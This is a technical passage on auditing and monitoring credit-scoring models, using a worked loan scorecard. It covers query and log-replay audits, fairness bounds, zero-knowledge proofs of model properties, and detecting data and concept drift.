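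Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model. With queries, auditors can test the specific model, including on situations that haven't happened yet. The same test works on any type of model, and the provider doesn't have to hand over parameters or data. They accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

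*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. An AI system has too many possible inputs to understand from queries alone, it argues, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. Queries also don't let an auditor study parts of a system separately, such as a filter that runs before the model. Many of the paper's other arguments concern techniques for neural networks, which are no use on a scorecard. The number of inputs isn't a problem for the loan card either, since an auditor can query all 27 profiles. But the point about separate parts still applies, because a rule outside the card could decline applicants before the card scores them.

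Providers object that wider access exposes trade secrets and personal data. The trade-secret objection is weak for short models. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, note that earlier researchers recovered logistic regressions and decision trees through queries alone. If the lender's system returns probabilities, an auditor can work out the loan card with seven queries. The first could describe an applicant with 50 per cent utilisation, no missed payments and three years at the same address, for whom the system returns 0.083, or log-odds of −2.4. Changing only the time at address to 8 months gives 0.130, or −1.9, so a recent move adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Five more such changes reveal the other differences between bands. The auditor can then predict the remaining 20 profiles, so withholding the points table from them protects almost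 nothing.

The privacy objection is stronger, because training data and logs contain people's financial records. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. The auditor's tests can run on the provider's servers, much as Amsterdam's staff ran the journalists' tests. In one version of this, auditors develop their tests freely on a mock model and mock data before the provider runs them on the real model and data. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the provider's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Finally, contracts and professional rules can bind auditors to secrecy, as they do financial auditors.

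An auditor shouldn't assume that the results of a query-based audit match how the system behaves in practice, although Cen and Alur write that they are guaranteed to. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases involving Meta that show the risk. In one, researchers discovered inconsistencies in data that the company had given them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of it. Whatever the reasons, conclusions drawn from such data or behaviour may not hold for ordinary users.

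### Replaying logged decisions

The simplest check of the live system uses its decision log. The auditor enters the recorded inputs of each case into the documented card and compares the result with the logged score and decision. If a share d of all decisions deviates from the card, a random sample of n cases misses every deviation with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of decisions deviate, a sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 decisions deviate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the log holds 50,000 decisions or five million.

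The number of cases needed also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the lender uses the documented card, a clean sample of any size does not overturn that presumption. If the lender has to prove it, 100 clean cases are weak evidence, because a lender that deviated from the card in 1 per cent of cases would still have a clean sample of that size more than a third of the time.

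The auditor should compare scores as well as decisions. Suppose the live system never received edit 7, which lowered the value for a recent move from 0.6 to 0.5. The missing edit changes the decision for only 0.9 per cent of applicants, so a comparison of 300 decisions would miss the fault about 7 per cent of the time. But it changes the score of everyone who moved in the last year, a fifth of all applicants, so a comparison of 20 scores would miss it about 1 per cent of the time. The readable card makes the fault easy to locate, since every mismatch would involve a recent move and a difference of 0.1 in the log-odds.

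A random sample can miss errors that affect a small group. If applicants under 25 make up 5 per cent of the log and the system gets one in ten of their cases wrong, the overall deviation rate is 0.5 per cent. A random sample of 300 would miss all of these errors 22 per cent of the time. A sample of 60 cases drawn from the under-25s would miss them about 0.2 per cent of the time.

A computer can replay an entire log in seconds, so sampling matters most for checking by hand whether the log is right. Replay relies on the log being complete and its inputs being true. The auditor can test completeness by taking records from outside the log, such as refusal letters and loan contracts, and looking for each one in the log, and can test the inputs by checking them against the application forms and credit files.

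Without this second test, replay can miss errors made before scoring. If the lender's system turns a blank moving date into 0 months and logs the 0, the documented card will reproduce the same wrong score. The log should therefore record both the value received and the value the card used. It should also record the card's result separately from the officer's final decision, so that overrides aren't mistaken for faults in the model.

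The auditor can also gather evidence independently of the lender. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor sends queries and checks whether the replies fit those cases about as well as a competent model's would. If the replies fit much worse, they may not come from the model customers face. The auditor has to keep the cases private, because a good fit proves little if the provider already knows them.

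This method assumes that the real model is reasonably accurate on the auditor's cases. Otherwise, an honest provider with a poor model would look dishonest. The method also suits loans less well than tasks with clear answers, because even a good scorecard can't predict which riskier borrowers will default. A lender's auditor would do better to ask applicants for their decision letters and application details, then check whether the live system's decisions match those the documented scorecard would give.

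### How much a sample of answers reveals about a group difference

Sometimes an auditor has only a sample of answers and wants to know whether the model approves one group more often than another. How much the sample reveals depends on how flexible the model could be. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyse this for an auditor who knows the model's class, such as linear models or trees up to a certain depth. Several models in the class may agree with every sampled answer and still treat the remaining people differently. The researchers measure the remaining uncertainty as

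the largest difference in group gap between any two models that match the sample

The group gap here is one group's approval rate minus the other's. It ranges from −1 to +1, so the uncertainty can't exceed 2.

For a class that can fit any set of answers, the uncertainty is

2 − (share of group A sampled + share of group B sampled)

If a model could treat applicants outside the audit sample in any way, sampling 10 per cent of each group would narrow the possible range of the gap between their approval rates only from 200 percentage points to 180. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants under 25 and 800 older ones, and the auditor sees the model's decisions for 20 and 80 of them. The model approved 12 of the 20 and 72 of the 80. Across all applicants, it might approve between 12 and 192 of the younger group, or 6 to 96 per cent, and between 72 and 792 of the older group, or 9 to 99 per cent. The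 younger group's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 93 points below the older group's to 87 points above it, a range of 180 points.

Choosing the cases cleverly doesn't help with such a class, because the formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor samples. Using all 100 queries on the younger group would reduce the uncertainty to 1.5, but the auditor would then know nothing about the older group.

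This is a much stricter standard than an ordinary margin of error. If the auditor knows that the model is fixed and the answers are genuine, a random sample of 300 people from each group measures the gap to within about 8 percentage points, however complicated the model is. The figure of 1.8 applies when the sampled answers are the only evidence linking the audited model to the one in use. The auditor can also link them by replaying logs and checking parameters.

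An auditor who knows that the model comes from a small class also needs fewer queries. Godinot and colleagues cite an earlier result that the number of random queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible models. Suppose the auditor knows that the model is a loan card with the usual bands, starting value and threshold, and that each of its nine weights has one decimal place and lies between −2.0 and 2.0. There are about 330 trillion such cards, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 33. For a class that can give 22,268 people any combination of answers, the logarithm is about 15,400.

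The researchers tested this on three public datasets, covering 395 students, 6,172 people scored by COMPAS and 22,268 adults with known incomes. They tried 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons (a simple relative of neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, with samples of 10 per cent. They measured flexibility by giving cases random labels and checking how well each class of model could fit them.

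On the two larger datasets, linear models left very little uncertainty under any setting. They left more on the student data because even linear models could fit many of the labels there. The most flexible tree models could fit any labels on the student and income data, and the uncertainty they left was close to the maximum. The effect was weaker on the COMPAS data, where none of the model classes could fit random labels well.

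The settings that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, particularly on the two larger datasets. A lender that tunes a tree for accuracy will therefore often get one that can be audited with a modest sample. But in most of the tests, the accuracy of the hardest setting to audit was within 1 per cent of the best. An auditor can't tell from a good accuracy figure whether the lender's tree is easy to audit, and should ask for its depth and number of leaves.

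Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than query access. Their result supports this directly for flexible models and indirectly for simple ones, because an auditor who doesn't know the model's class is in the same position as one facing a class that can fit anything. Someone has to inspect the parameters and confirm that the model is a short scorecard before queries become informative. A cap on complexity therefore makes a model easier to read and makes each answer more informative to an outsider. The cap has to be tight enough to limit what the model can fit, since a tree with 128 levels belongs to a readable family but may fit almost anything.

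Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much wider than measured a gap could be after a limited number of checks. If the model could give any answer outside the sample, the possible increase is at least

(N − B) / size of the larger group

where B is the number of cases checked and N is the number of people for whom a different answer would widen the gap. Take two groups of 500, with 350 approvals in one and 300 in the other, a gap of 10 points. A different answer would widen the gap for the 150 refused in the first group and the 300 approved in the second, so N is 450. Even 100 well-chosen checks leave room for an increase of at least 70 points.

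This measure counts only changes that widen the gap, so it depends on which cases are chosen, unlike the formula of Godinot and colleagues. In experiments with logistic regressions and neural networks, the remaining uncertainty was smaller than the theory allows for unlimited models. Choosing cases close to the decision threshold worked better than choosing them at random, especially for neural networks. On the loan card, an auditor could start with the two profiles at 0.198, just below the threshold of 0.20.

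Auditors also have to allow for legitimate updates. Forbidding any change to the model's answers on audited cases could make updating nearly impossible. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the owner announce the class of models it may switch to, and that the auditor identify which of them keep the same group gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that the auditor can do this for every finite class, given enough data, but not for every infinite one. Cards with nine rounded weights are a finite class, so the lender could ask its auditor to approve a range of possible January refits in advance.

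### Auditing with explanations

An auditor who can't see a model's parameters may still get an explanation with each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries these explanations save when the auditor is checking whether the model is sensitive to a particular input. A model is sensitive to gender, for example, if two applicants who differ only in gender can get different answers.

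Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of this kind until a pair gets two different answers. The arithmetic is the same as for replaying logs.

One query is enough to find a linear model's relative weights if the explanation is a counterfactual, here meaning the nearest case with the opposite answer. The shortest path to a straight boundary is at right angles to it, so the change in each input is proportional to that input's weight. If the nearest approved case has a different income but the same age, the weight on age is zero. This method needs inputs that vary continuously, so it wouldn't work directly on a scorecard that groups inputs into bands.

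Another kind of explanation, the anchor, describes a region around the case in which the answer stays the same. In the worst case, the number of queries the auditor needs still grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does without explanations. In tests on the income data with typical anchors, however, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the weights equally well.

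For decision trees, the explanation is the path of conditions that led to the answer. The auditor checks whether the input appears in that path and, if it doesn't, changes a value to reach another branch. In the worst case, this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes (the points where it splits or ends). Yadav and colleagues found that it usually takes far fewer. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

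| Data and input of interest | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Larger trees don't always need more queries, because they may use the input in more places. An auditor who has the tree itself could search the file for the word "sex" without any queries, though neither querying the model nor searching the file detects a proxy.

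These counts assume that the answers and explanations are true. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could not tell from queries if all the answers came from another model, and they suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations are in doubt, the auditor can check some of them. A query can confirm that a counterfactual gets the opposite answer, but it can be very hard to confirm that no nearer case does. Checking anchors can take more queries than testing random pairs, and then the auditor might as well ignore the explanations.

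### Proving facts about a secret model

Some organisations have good reasons to keep a model secret. A fraud detector, for instance, may stop working if fraudsters can read it. Ajarra and Basu address this with bias probes, which compare people from different groups to estimate the gap between those groups, while leaving several different models compatible with the answers. They find that there is still a trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing. Alternatively, the owner can use cryptography to prove particular facts about the model without showing it.

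The first step is a commitment, a code that the owner computes from the model file and a random number and then publishes. A commitment is binding, meaning that the owner can't later pass off a different model as the committed one, and hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the model. The random number prevents others from identifying a short model by trying every possibility. If the lender published an ordinary hash of the nine weights, a computer that tried ten billion cards a second could go through all 330 trillion in about nine hours and find the match.

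The second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the model's owner convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the statement is false, the owner has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. An auditor who wants to connect the audited model with real decisions needs two kinds of proof. One shows that the committed model meets a requirement, such as a fairness limit, and the other shows that a particular output, such as this applicant's score of 0.269, came from that model.

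Some of the first such proofs concerned decision trees. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes an earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that the owner trained a tree or a random forest with a particular fairness method. This proof covers only training, so the owner must produce a separate proof for each decision. FairProof proves that a neural network treats similar people similarly, but it takes about four minutes per query for a network with just 130 parameters, which is too slow for most lenders.

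OATH avoids this delay by checking a sample of answers later. The owner first commits to a model and proves that it is fair on calibration data. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to their query, and the owner answers with about 0.23 seconds of extra work. At the audit, the owner proves that a random sample of the answers came from the committed model and that the gap between groups of real customers stayed within the limit. The proofs take an average of about 0.005 seconds per query for a logistic regression and 9.7 seconds for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

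This is a cryptographic form of log replay. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of customers, just as 300 cases are enough for a log of any size. The customers' commitments also prevent the owner from altering the recorded queries, but they can't correct a query that was wrong from the start, such as one with a false moving date.

Testing a model on a dataset requires a proof for every case, and the result applies only to those cases. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, instead use the model's parameters and a few summary statistics to prove a limit on the gap between two groups. For each input feature, the statistics are the difference between the groups' averages and the largest distance of any value from its group's average. In a logistic regression, a change in the log-odds can change the probability by at most a quarter as much, so the weights and summary statistics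 limit how far apart the groups' average probabilities can be. FairZK applies similar reasoning to each layer of a neural network. It produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which the researchers estimate is about 10,000 times faster than earlier systems.

The proof is fast, but it gives only an upper limit, so a fair model may fail if the limit is loose. The summary statistics can come from a national census, but a lender's applicants may differ from the national population. The limit also applies to average probabilities, while a lender makes decisions using a threshold. If everyone in one group has a default probability of 0.15, and the other group is split evenly between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages are equal, but a lender with a threshold of 0.20 would refuse nobody in the first group and half of the second.

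Owners can also prove facts about the training data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the owner publishes commitments to the data and the finished weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. The owner can then answer questions about the data or the weights, with a proof for each answer. For example, a lender could prove that its training data had no column for nationality. The researchers put the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Their method reveals the type and structure of the model. It also doesn't prevent the owner from using bad data, so a proof about a column labelled "default" can't establish that the borrowers defaulted.

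Hiding the loan card's nine numbers this way would be complicated and achieve little, because seven queries can reveal them. SCHUFA has published its points table, so a lender would have to explain why its own table needs more protection. The commitment is still useful without secrecy, because a dated code held by the auditor shows which card the lender had on a given day.

The order of the steps also matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate earned on test data known in advance may not hold on fresh data. Fixing the model first and then testing it on fresh data, independent of both the model and its training data, avoids this problem. For example, the lender could deposit its commitment on 1 March, and the auditor could then test the card on a random sample of applications that arrive in April.

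## Following the model when the data change

A loan card that nobody edits after its audit will give the same applicant the same score five years later. Over that time, different people may start to apply, and people with the same score may repay more or less often than before. Rereading the card can't reveal either change.

The lender therefore needs to compare the inputs of new applicants every month with those of the people it built the card for, and to check the average score and the share of applicants refused. Once the loans are old enough, it compares actual defaults with predicted ones, overall and for each score band. It then decides whether to leave the card alone, recalibrate it by changing the constant, edit a single weight, or refit all the weights. The monitoring plan that the AI Act requires is a good place to set out in advance which results would lead to which decision.

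### When different people apply

Suppose more applicants have nearly used up their credit limits, while missed payments and months at address stay the same. This is covariate drift. Lenders usually measure it with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over all bands of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Here p is a band's share of applicants when the lender built the card, and q is its share now.

| Utilisation | Added to log-odds | Old share (p) | New share (q) | PSI term | Change in mean log-odds |
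|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | −0.6 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30–80% | 0 | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 | 0 |
| Over 80% | +0.9 | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 | +0.135 |
| Total | | | | 0.137 | +0.135 |

The two totals are close only by coincidence, since the PSI ignores the card's weights. The mean log-odds rise by exactly 0.135, and utilisation accounts for the whole rise. This holds even if the inputs are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With an opaque model, the lender could measure the rise in the average score just as easily but would need an explanation method to divide it among the inputs.

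If the three characteristics are independent, the average predicted probability of default rises from 12.8 to 14.5 per cent and the share of applicants refused from 15.1 to 18.4 per cent. The card may still be accurate. If people with high utilisation default as often as it predicts, the lender has riskier applicants and no reason to change the weights.

A common rule is to take no action if the PSI is below 0.10, investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model if it is higher. Under this rule, the lender should investigate the change in utilisation. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these limits to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who also named the index. The limits don't depend on the number of people or categories. In simulations with 50 people in ten equally common categories, the PSI exceeded 0.25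 in 24 per cent of samples even though the population had not changed.

The researchers also object that the PSI almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500 when its true value was 0.10. This objection is weaker, because a PSI with a true value of 0.10 should fall below 0.25 in a large sample. The result shows only that a lender worried about a shift of that size needs a lower limit.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite problem, since in a large sample it can detect shifts too small to matter. With three bands, a PSI of 0.137 is statistically significant in a sample of more than about 45 applicants, but with 10,000 applicants so is a PSI of 0.0006. Potgieter and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the largest acceptable shift in any category, such as five percentage points, and testing whether the real shift is larger. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*,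 makes the same argument about accuracy, since with enough data a test can detect a fall from 95 to 94.99 per cent. Heinrichs also warns that false alarms accumulate over repeated tests. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent.

Summary figures can hide changes. If the lender calculated the PSI for only two categories, approved and refused, it would get 0.008, although refusals rose by more than a fifth. Shifts in two inputs can also cancel out, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Suppose the share of applicants with over 60 months at their address rose from 40 to 65 per cent, while the share with under 12 months fell from 20 to 8 per cent. This would lower the mean log-odds by 0.135, exactly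 offsetting the effect of higher utilisation. Du Pisanie and colleagues also advise checking the values within bands, because typical utilisation could rise from 40 to 75 per cent without anyone changing band.

The PSI also can't distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how lenders measure them. If a bank cuts a customer's credit limit from €4,000 to €3,000, utilisation on a €2,500 debt rises from 63 to 83 per cent, and the card adds 0.9 to the log-odds even though the customer has not borrowed any more. The lender has to find out why utilisation rose before it decides what to do.

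### When similar people repay differently

Concept drift is harder to detect. Suppose the lender looks at 400 borrowers who had lived at their address for under 12 months when they applied. The card gave 280 of them a default probability of 0.130 and the other 120 a probability of 0.198. The average is 15 per cent, so the lender expected about 60 defaults, but only 36 people defaulted. If the predictions were right, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 7.1. The result is therefore

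z = (36 − 60) / 7.1 = −3.4

A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Monitoring the inputs could not have shown this. If recent movers still made up 20 per cent of applicants, with the same utilisation and missed payments as before, every PSI would be zero and the scores would look normal.

The lender next checks borrowers who had lived at their address for longer. If they also defaulted much less than predicted, the constant is the likely cause. Suppose they defaulted as predicted, which points to the weight for a recent move. Recent movers defaulted at a rate of 9 per cent (log-odds of −2.31), compared with a predicted 15 per cent (−1.73), so the weight should fall by about 0.58, from 0.5 to roughly −0.1. The margin of error is about 0.34, so the right value could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.3. The lender can conclude that 0.5 is too high, but the range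 is too wide to settle on a replacement.

If the lender set the weight to 0, the applicant in the first worked example, who had high utilisation and a recent move, would get the loan. But the 400 borrowers all had profiles that qualify for a loan under the card, and the lender has no outcomes for people it declined. It would have to assume that recent movers with high utilisation have become safer too, or test this by lending to a random sample of them.

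Outcomes also arrive late. The lender defines default over 24 months in its documentation, so it can't fully assess loans from January 2027 until January 2029. Counting early is misleading because a borrower who defaults after three months enters the figures immediately, while one who repays counts as a success only after 24 months. A fairer early check compares new borrowers with earlier ones at the same point in their loans, for example by counting late payments at six months.

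Using a model can change the relationships it depends on. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* notes this about a diagnostic tool. If the lender tells refused applicants to get their utilisation below 30 per cent, some will ask for a higher credit limit instead of paying down their debt. Low utilisation may then become a weaker sign of low credit risk.

### Finding the relationship that changed

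*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) tested whether standard monitors would detect a change in the relationship between variables. The researchers used survey data to train an XGBoost model that predicts which technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition. They then built a simulator of the data and, in 20 steps, halved the strength of the link between treatment and reporting that mental health interferes with work. The input distributions stayed the same, but the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

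Tests on the affected input raised no alarm, and neither did a method that looks for unusual combinations of inputs. Another monitor, which tracked whichever of the 22 inputs had changed most, raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points measured. The researchers reasonably call these alarms noise, since the simulation did not change the inputs. But a team using this monitor would have wasted time looking for a change in the inputs.

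The researchers also tested an alarm that compares predictions with outcomes. It first went off at step 6 when outcomes were available immediately, and at step 10 when they arrived a week late. With a month's delay it never went off, partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks and ended before step 24, when the alarm would have come.

Lafrance and colleagues propose running such simulations before a model goes into use, to find out how much change it can tolerate. In their example, precision fell below a chosen minimum of 0.70 when the link had weakened by about 35 per cent, with a margin from 21 to 44 per cent. Weakening the links for four other important inputs by up to half did not push precision below that minimum.

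For the loan card, the same exercise takes only arithmetic. The lender's threshold of 0.20 corresponds to log-odds of −1.39. The card approves people with 30–80 per cent utilisation, one missed payment and over 60 months at their address, whose log-odds are −1.6. If the true effect of one missed payment rose from 0.7 to more than 0.91, these people's risk would exceed the threshold, but the card would still approve them.

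Once outcomes arrive, the lender can monitor each weight separately. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, do this with a quantity that, for logistic regression, is

(outcome − predicted probability) × input

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. For each weight, this quantity averages zero over the training data and moves away from zero when the relationship changes. The input for the recent-move weight is 1 for recent movers and 0 for everyone else, so the average for the 400 borrowers is (36 − 60)/400 = −0.06.

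The researchers applied the method to 196,587 credit card customers from 2003 to 2008, of whom 3,536 defaulted within nine months. They trained models on the data up to 2005, set the alarm limits using data from 2006, and monitored the rest. The method signalled consistently from about March 2007, ten months before a chart of classification errors did. The error chart is a weak comparison, though, because it reduces each predicted probability to a yes or no and so misses changes in risk that don't cross the cut-off. Comparing predicted and actual default rates would have been a harder test.

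Logistic regression and a neural network gave very similar results, so readability did not help to detect the drift, but it did help to diagnose it. Charts of the logistic regression's parameters showed the constant rising, which meant that people with the same inputs were defaulting more often. They also showed that an older risk score should be given less weight. The researchers first had to adjust for correlations between inputs, which had mixed the inputs' effects across the charts.

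*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) presents TRIPODD, a method that attributes drift to individual inputs without needing readable parameters. TRIPODD measures how much an input reduces the model's error when added to each possible set of the other inputs. It compares the results for old and new cases, and flags the input as a source of drift if the difference is larger than the difference between random mixtures of the two. With three inputs, each input needs four comparisons. That number doubles with every additional input, so for models with many inputs the method uses only a sample of the possible sets.

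In eight tests on artificial data with known changes, TRIPODD found every change in seven tests and 80 per cent of the changes in the other. It raised no false alarms in five tests, but in its worst test 60 per cent of its alarms were false. A simpler method that checks only the distribution of each input missed every change in two of the tests. On all five real datasets, that method raised an alarm every time it examined new data.

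TRIPODD also needs outcomes, and its tests used neural networks. It leaves out an input by setting its value to zero, which would be a mistake on the loan card because zero months at an address would make every applicant a recent mover. A lender should instead leave out the points for that characteristic. For a card this short, comparing predicted and actual defaults in each band gives much of the same information.

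### Whether readable models cope better with drift

Few studies directly compare readable and opaque models under drift. In one of the largest, *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024), Dong, Sinha and colleagues used records of 227,087 UK heart operations. They trained five kinds of model on operations from 2012 to 2016 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on operations from 2017 to 2019. All of them, including logistic regression, got worse on at least three of the study's five measures. XGBoost and a random forest performed best overall.

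EuroSCORE II, an established formula that uses 18 facts about the patient, performed worst. It is a logistic regression, but one of the new models was also a logistic regression with the same inputs, and it did better. EuroSCORE II therefore probably did worse because it was built on older data from other hospitals, not because it was readable. The study did not include an EBM.

Evidence is mixed on whether simple models still predict probabilities accurately when the data change, so a lender can't assume that its scorecard will stay accurate because it is simple. The usual measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical studies, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept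 a slope of about 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But it cites another logistic regression, for dialysis patients, with a slope of 1.567.

Readable models have a clearer advantage when the lender has to explain decisions after an update. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied a fraud detector on payment data in which more than half of the 376 inputs had changed in distribution but there was no detectable concept drift. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five inputs it ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. Explanations from the old model still identified inputs that mattered to retrained models, but consistently less well than new explanations did. A lender with an opaque model should therefore produce and test its explanations again after every retraining. With a scorecard,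 the reasons follow directly from the new weights, although the lender still has to update any reference values it uses.

A model's explanations can stay the same even when it no longer works well. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, altered the inputs to tree-based models and found that SHAP rankings of the inputs could stay the same while false positives rose for protected groups. A frozen scorecard's weights never change, so their stability doesn't show that the scorecard still works.

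### Comparing a refitted model with the old one

When outcomes no longer match predictions, the lender can adjust the model's constant alone, re-estimate all the weights, or add new inputs. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* cites studies that recommend trying simple updates first and making larger revisions only when the dataset is relatively large.

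A simple update can still affect many people. Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 13 per cent instead of the predicted 10, and the increase does not depend on their inputs. The lender would raise the model's constant by about 0.3, from −2.0 to −1.7. The applicants' risk ranking would stay the same, but four more profiles would exceed the threshold. With the original mix of applicants, refusals would rise from 15 to 26 per cent.

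If the lender refits the whole model, it should compare the old and new shape functions. A curve can move even when the relationship stays the same, because an EBM's curves average zero over the training data. The card's values for utilisation (−0.6, 0 and +0.9) average zero over the original applicants but 0.135 over the new ones. An EBM that learned the same relationship from the new applicants would therefore lower each value by 0.135, to −0.735, −0.135 and +0.765, and raise the constant by 0.135, leaving every prediction the same.

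| Possible reason for a changed curve | Check |
|---|---|
| Different centring | Centre both curves on the same group of applicants |
| Sampling noise | Refit on many random resamples of the new loans and look at the spread |
| Switch to an equally good model | Refit on the old data with different random seeds, and compare both models on later loans |
| New software or settings | Refit on the old data with the new software |
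| Different borrowers accepted | Compare only profiles that the lender approved in both periods |
| Changed relationship | See whether the difference survives the other checks and improves predictions on later loans |

When a curve has many steps, some will move a lot by chance, so the lender should look for changes that are large compared with the spread and continue across neighbouring steps.

A switch between equally good models from the Rashomon set is harder to recognise. Suppose a model uses both months at address and months in the current job, and the refit moves most of the weight from the first to the second. Moving house might now matter less, but the lender doesn't need drift to explain the difference if refits on the old data vary just as much. If the old model also predicts later loans as well as the new one, the lender has good reason to keep it, because switching would change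 the decisions for some applicants without improving the predictions.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

The table applies the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification to the loan card. The answers are judgements because the definition gives no numerical limits.

| Event | Documentation | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants change but the card does not | Update the test results and risks | Probably not, because the lender has not changed the system |
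| Weights change within limits planned in advance | New version, log entry and test reports | Should not be necessary |
| Weights change beyond those limits | The same, plus the reason for exceeding them | Depends on whether the change affects compliance |
| The lender adds an input | Also revise the general logic and the account of the data | Probably |
| The lender starts using the card to set interest rates | Also revise the intended purpose, risks and instructions | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

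The lender should repeat its tests on different groups in all these cases, even if the card stays the same. In Amsterdam's pilot, the pattern of bias reversed when the model was used on new applicants.

Limits on the weights alone aren't enough, because a small change can affect many people. Edit 7 lowered a weight by 0.1 and changed the decision for about 0.9 per cent of applicants, whereas raising the constant by 0.3 would change it for 11 per cent. The lender should also limit the share of decisions that an update may change, overall and for each group.

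Suppose the plan allows a weight to change by up to 0.2 and an update to change up to 2 per cent of decisions. Lowering the weight for a recent move from 0.5 to 0 would break both limits, because the weight would change by 0.5 and the decision would change for 3.2 per cent of applicants. The lender should review its original assessment before making the edit, even though every changed decision would go from refusal to approval.
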